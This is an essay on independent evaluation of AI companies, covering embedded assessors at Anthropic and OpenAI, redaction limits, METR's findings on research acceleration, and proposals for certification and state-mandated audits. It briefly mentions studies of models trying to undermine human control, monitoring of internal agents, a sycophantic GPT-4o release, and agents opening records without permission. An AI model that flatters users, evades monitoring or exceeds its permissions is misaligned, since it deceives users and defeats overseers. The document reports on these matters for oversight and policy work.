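That month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. OpenAI's Sam Altman soon promised employee-like access too.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had started work on these terms. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. The six members of the METR team use Anthropic's equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

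OpenAI divided the work among METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a non-profit that studies how models behave) and Goodfire (a company that analyses models' inner workings). It named the four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November.

| Assessor | What it examines | Access | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and how it develops them | Six people with employee-like access | Its own reports, with redactions |
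| METR at OpenAI | Unwanted behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Versions of the model from that run, with training, test and monitoring records | Its own findings, with redactions and possible delays |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, data and staff | Two reports, with limits on what it learns from staff |
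| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models and selected tests | One report, without results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Its researchers work with OpenAI's | Some findings; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

OpenAI's terms are narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The ban on publishing results from internal models is the most serious limit, because faults that arise before release were a main reason for sending assessors inside. A safety committee of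 the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report, including those results.

Conversations with staff are restricted too. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who wanted to report a problem discreetly would probably not contact the team. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*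 (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes, correctly on the published terms, that the programme does not meet Altman's promise.

In the principles it issued in September, OpenAI also asks for time to fix findings before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay makes sense for a security hole that attackers could use. It is harder to justify when the finding is that the company skipped one of its own tests, because outsiders could not exploit that.

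METR and Transluce take no payment for this work, although the companies supply free computing. Other arrangements involve more money. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, and mentions a report that OpenAI had considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses deploy AI, so it benefits commercially when they trust the technology. Anthropic wants evaluators who don't depend on it financially, but acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund them.

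### What the assessors have published

OpenAI's pilots are too recent to have produced reports, but METR has published its first long assessment from inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI speeds up the company's own research. Faster development would leave staff less time to find faults in each model before they build the next.

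Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's assessment took eleven weeks and the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, who held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised METR. On a combined benchmark score, the rate rose by a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or 1.4 when METR included other developers' models in the analysis.

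The report came out a week after the work ended, so redaction caused little delay. But Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could say that this had happened and list the kinds of evidence affected. When a committee of the British parliament asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to supply the missing material because it could help other developers move faster. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". ISO/IEC's definition of trustworthiness requires this kind of verification, but for now everyone else has to rely on METR's account of what it found.

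Even so, the public learned things it would not otherwise have known. In its public report in August, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of 2. In an unpublished version, the company was less certain and called it plausible that the true figure was higher, as Brinsa (2026) describes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

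In an earlier review, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February report, which relied partly on a staff survey to argue that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR found that the survey was too small to show much and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no", a mistake that questioning Claude would not have revealed. METR accepted the report's conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. METR has also tested how Anthropic and OpenAI monitor the AI agents they use internally, and it found gaps at OpenAI.

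### How independent METR is

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has given METR. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. The rules for accountants might disqualify an auditor with such ties.

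METR's reviews were more critical of Anthropic than would be expected if the ties had made METR lenient. Its lack of authority is a more serious problem, which critical reviews cannot solve. Anthropic can end its arrangement with METR, whereas a bank cannot send its regulator's supervisors home. In an older statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not intended to claim that it audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. Its current work goes well beyond what that statement described, but still depends on the companies' consent.

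### The market for lemons

METR's reports are long and technical, and most people who buy AI systems will never read them. In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) propose a certificate that these buyers can use. They see three gaps: buyers can't distinguish careful developers from imitators, evaluators test models instead of deployed systems, and hardly anyone measures whether a system does any good. The paper's publisher, the Digital Trust Council, promotes certification, so the paper is likely to make the best case for it.

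The first gap is based on the economist George Akerlof's 1970 argument about used cars, where a bad car is a "lemon". In an invented example, a carefully built AI system costs $80 to supply and is worth $100 to a buyer, while a carelessly built one costs $40 and is worth $50. Half the suppliers are careful, but they all advertise in the same words.

1. Buyers can't tell the systems apart, so they pay at most the average value, $75.
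2. Careful suppliers lose $5 on every sale. They leave the market or stop being careful.
3. Buyers realise that only careless systems remain, and now pay at most $50.
4. Nobody can buy a careful system any more, although buyers would gladly have paid more than it cost.

A reliable certificate would fix this market. If it added $10 to the cost of each sale, a careful supplier could charge up to $100 for a system that cost $90 in total. But suppose every supplier applies, and the certifier passes all the careful ones and half the careless ones. A third of certified systems then come from careless suppliers, so buyers pay only about $83 and careful suppliers lose money again.

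Voluntary disclosure is a weak substitute for outside assessment. Papakonstantinou and colleagues note that a company helps its critics and competitors when it lists its system's faults, and can avoid this by saying little. Anthropic took that risk when it published postmortems on Claude.

They also cite a survey of 56 people in venture capital. Of these, 73% thought that companies with better practices would do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. This shows that investors find it hard to judge companies, but it doesn't show that careful developers are giving up. Unlike someone who buys one used car, AI customers use a system every day and can switch to another. That protects them fairly well against frequent mistakes, but hardly at all against a backdoor or a rare deletion of data.

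### When the client pays the auditor

The reliability of a certificate depends on the audit behind it, and companies usually choose and pay their own auditors. The economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested the effect of this arrangement in an experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, that had to commission pollution audits. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, while independent measurements showed that 59% did.

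For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. In the second year they also paid more for accuracy. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant, and the plants polluted less. The changes were made together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Smoke is easier to remeasure than an AI company's safety, so a lenient auditor is harder to catch in AI, which probably makes the lesson stronger there.

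Papakonstantinou and colleagues ask for certifiers with no conflict of interest, and for regular checks on whether different certifiers reach the same verdicts. They don't specify who would choose or pay the certifiers.

### Procedures or results

They distinguish "responsible AI", which concerns what a company does internally, from "trustworthy AI", which concerns results that an outsider has verified. They argue that a certificate should cover the results, because good procedures can still produce a bad system.

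The French company Poly Implant Prothèse, for example, held a European certificate for its breast implants for more than a decade. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland reviewed the company's documents and quality system on visits it announced in advance. In 2010 French inspectors discovered that the company had been filling implants with cheap industrial silicone. Testing implants taken from hospital shelves could have exposed this.

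Papakonstantinou and colleagues compared ten existing schemes for AI, including the EU's AI Act and NIST's framework, and found that none required evidence that a system benefits the people it serves. They propose a certificate with several levels. The lowest would use test results, monitoring logs and incident records that many companies already keep, and higher levels would require better evidence of outcomes.

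The proposal's three models are weaker precedents for certifying outcomes than they seem, because only the ranking of medical evidence, from expert opinion up to randomised trials, deals mainly with results. SOC 2, a security audit that business customers demand from software suppliers, shows that buyers can make a voluntary certificate almost compulsory, but it mainly examines a company's security controls. LEED, the green building label, shows that people will use a simple rating of a complicated thing, but it mostly rewards how a building is designed and constructed.

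Results also arrive late. The flattering version of GPT-4o was in general use for less than a week, so a study of its effects would have described a model OpenAI had already withdrawn, whereas a better release rule could have stopped it beforehand. Rare disasters are even harder to detect. If a system causes serious harm once in 100,000 cases and a certifier follows 30,000, there is a 74% chance that the certifier sees no serious harm.

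Measuring a benefit also requires a comparison. The study that found fewer sepsis deaths after a hospital introduced Epic's alerts lacked a reliable comparison. To certify a benefit, an assessor would need to compare the hospital with similar ones that don't use the alerts, or have the alerts introduced first in randomly chosen wards. The certificate would apply to hospitals like the ones studied, and perhaps not to a small rural hospital.

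How often a failure happens is therefore a better guide to what an assessor should check than a general preference for procedures or results. An assessor can count wrong refunds, which happen every week. Deleted databases are rare, so the assessor should check the agent's permissions and watch somebody restore a backup. Counting breaches of procedure is also useful, because they happen more often than the harm they eventually cause. This supports Pan and colleagues' rule that an agent has failed if it finishes a task by opening records it had no permission to read. Their rule about invalid reasoning is a poor basis for certification, because an assessor can't reliably check whether an agent's reasoning is valid.

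### Audit duties in US states

Anthropic and OpenAI gave METR access voluntarily, but Illinois will soon make outside audits compulsory. SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large developers of frontier AI, the most advanced models. The audits start in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. California and New York require such developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, which an auditor could check, but neither state requires an independent audit.

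Connecticut is trying something closer to certification. Under HB 5222, which the governor signed in June 2026, the state will run a pilot in which independent verification organisations assess whether AI systems meet safety and governance objectives that the state has set. Papakonstantinou and colleagues treat this as early evidence that lawmakers want independent verification. The pilot is at least a useful experiment, because neither the developer nor the certifier can lower the state's objectives.

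A legal duty solves METR's problem of depending on an invitation, but not the conflict of interest that Gujarat's plant auditors had. The state could address this by assigning auditors from an approved list, paying them from a levy on all large developers and sending a second team to repeat part of every tenth audit. The auditors would need to choose for themselves which incident records, training runs and employees to examine. If a trade secret prevents publication, the regulator should still receive the full evidence, so that at least one public body can check the auditor's conclusion.

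Annual audits are also infrequent compared with changes in the systems they cover. Anthropic's routing fault lasted about six weeks, and OpenAI changes its default model several times a year. The auditor should therefore sample releases from the whole year, including any the company withdrew, and ask for the test results that staff had when they approved each release.
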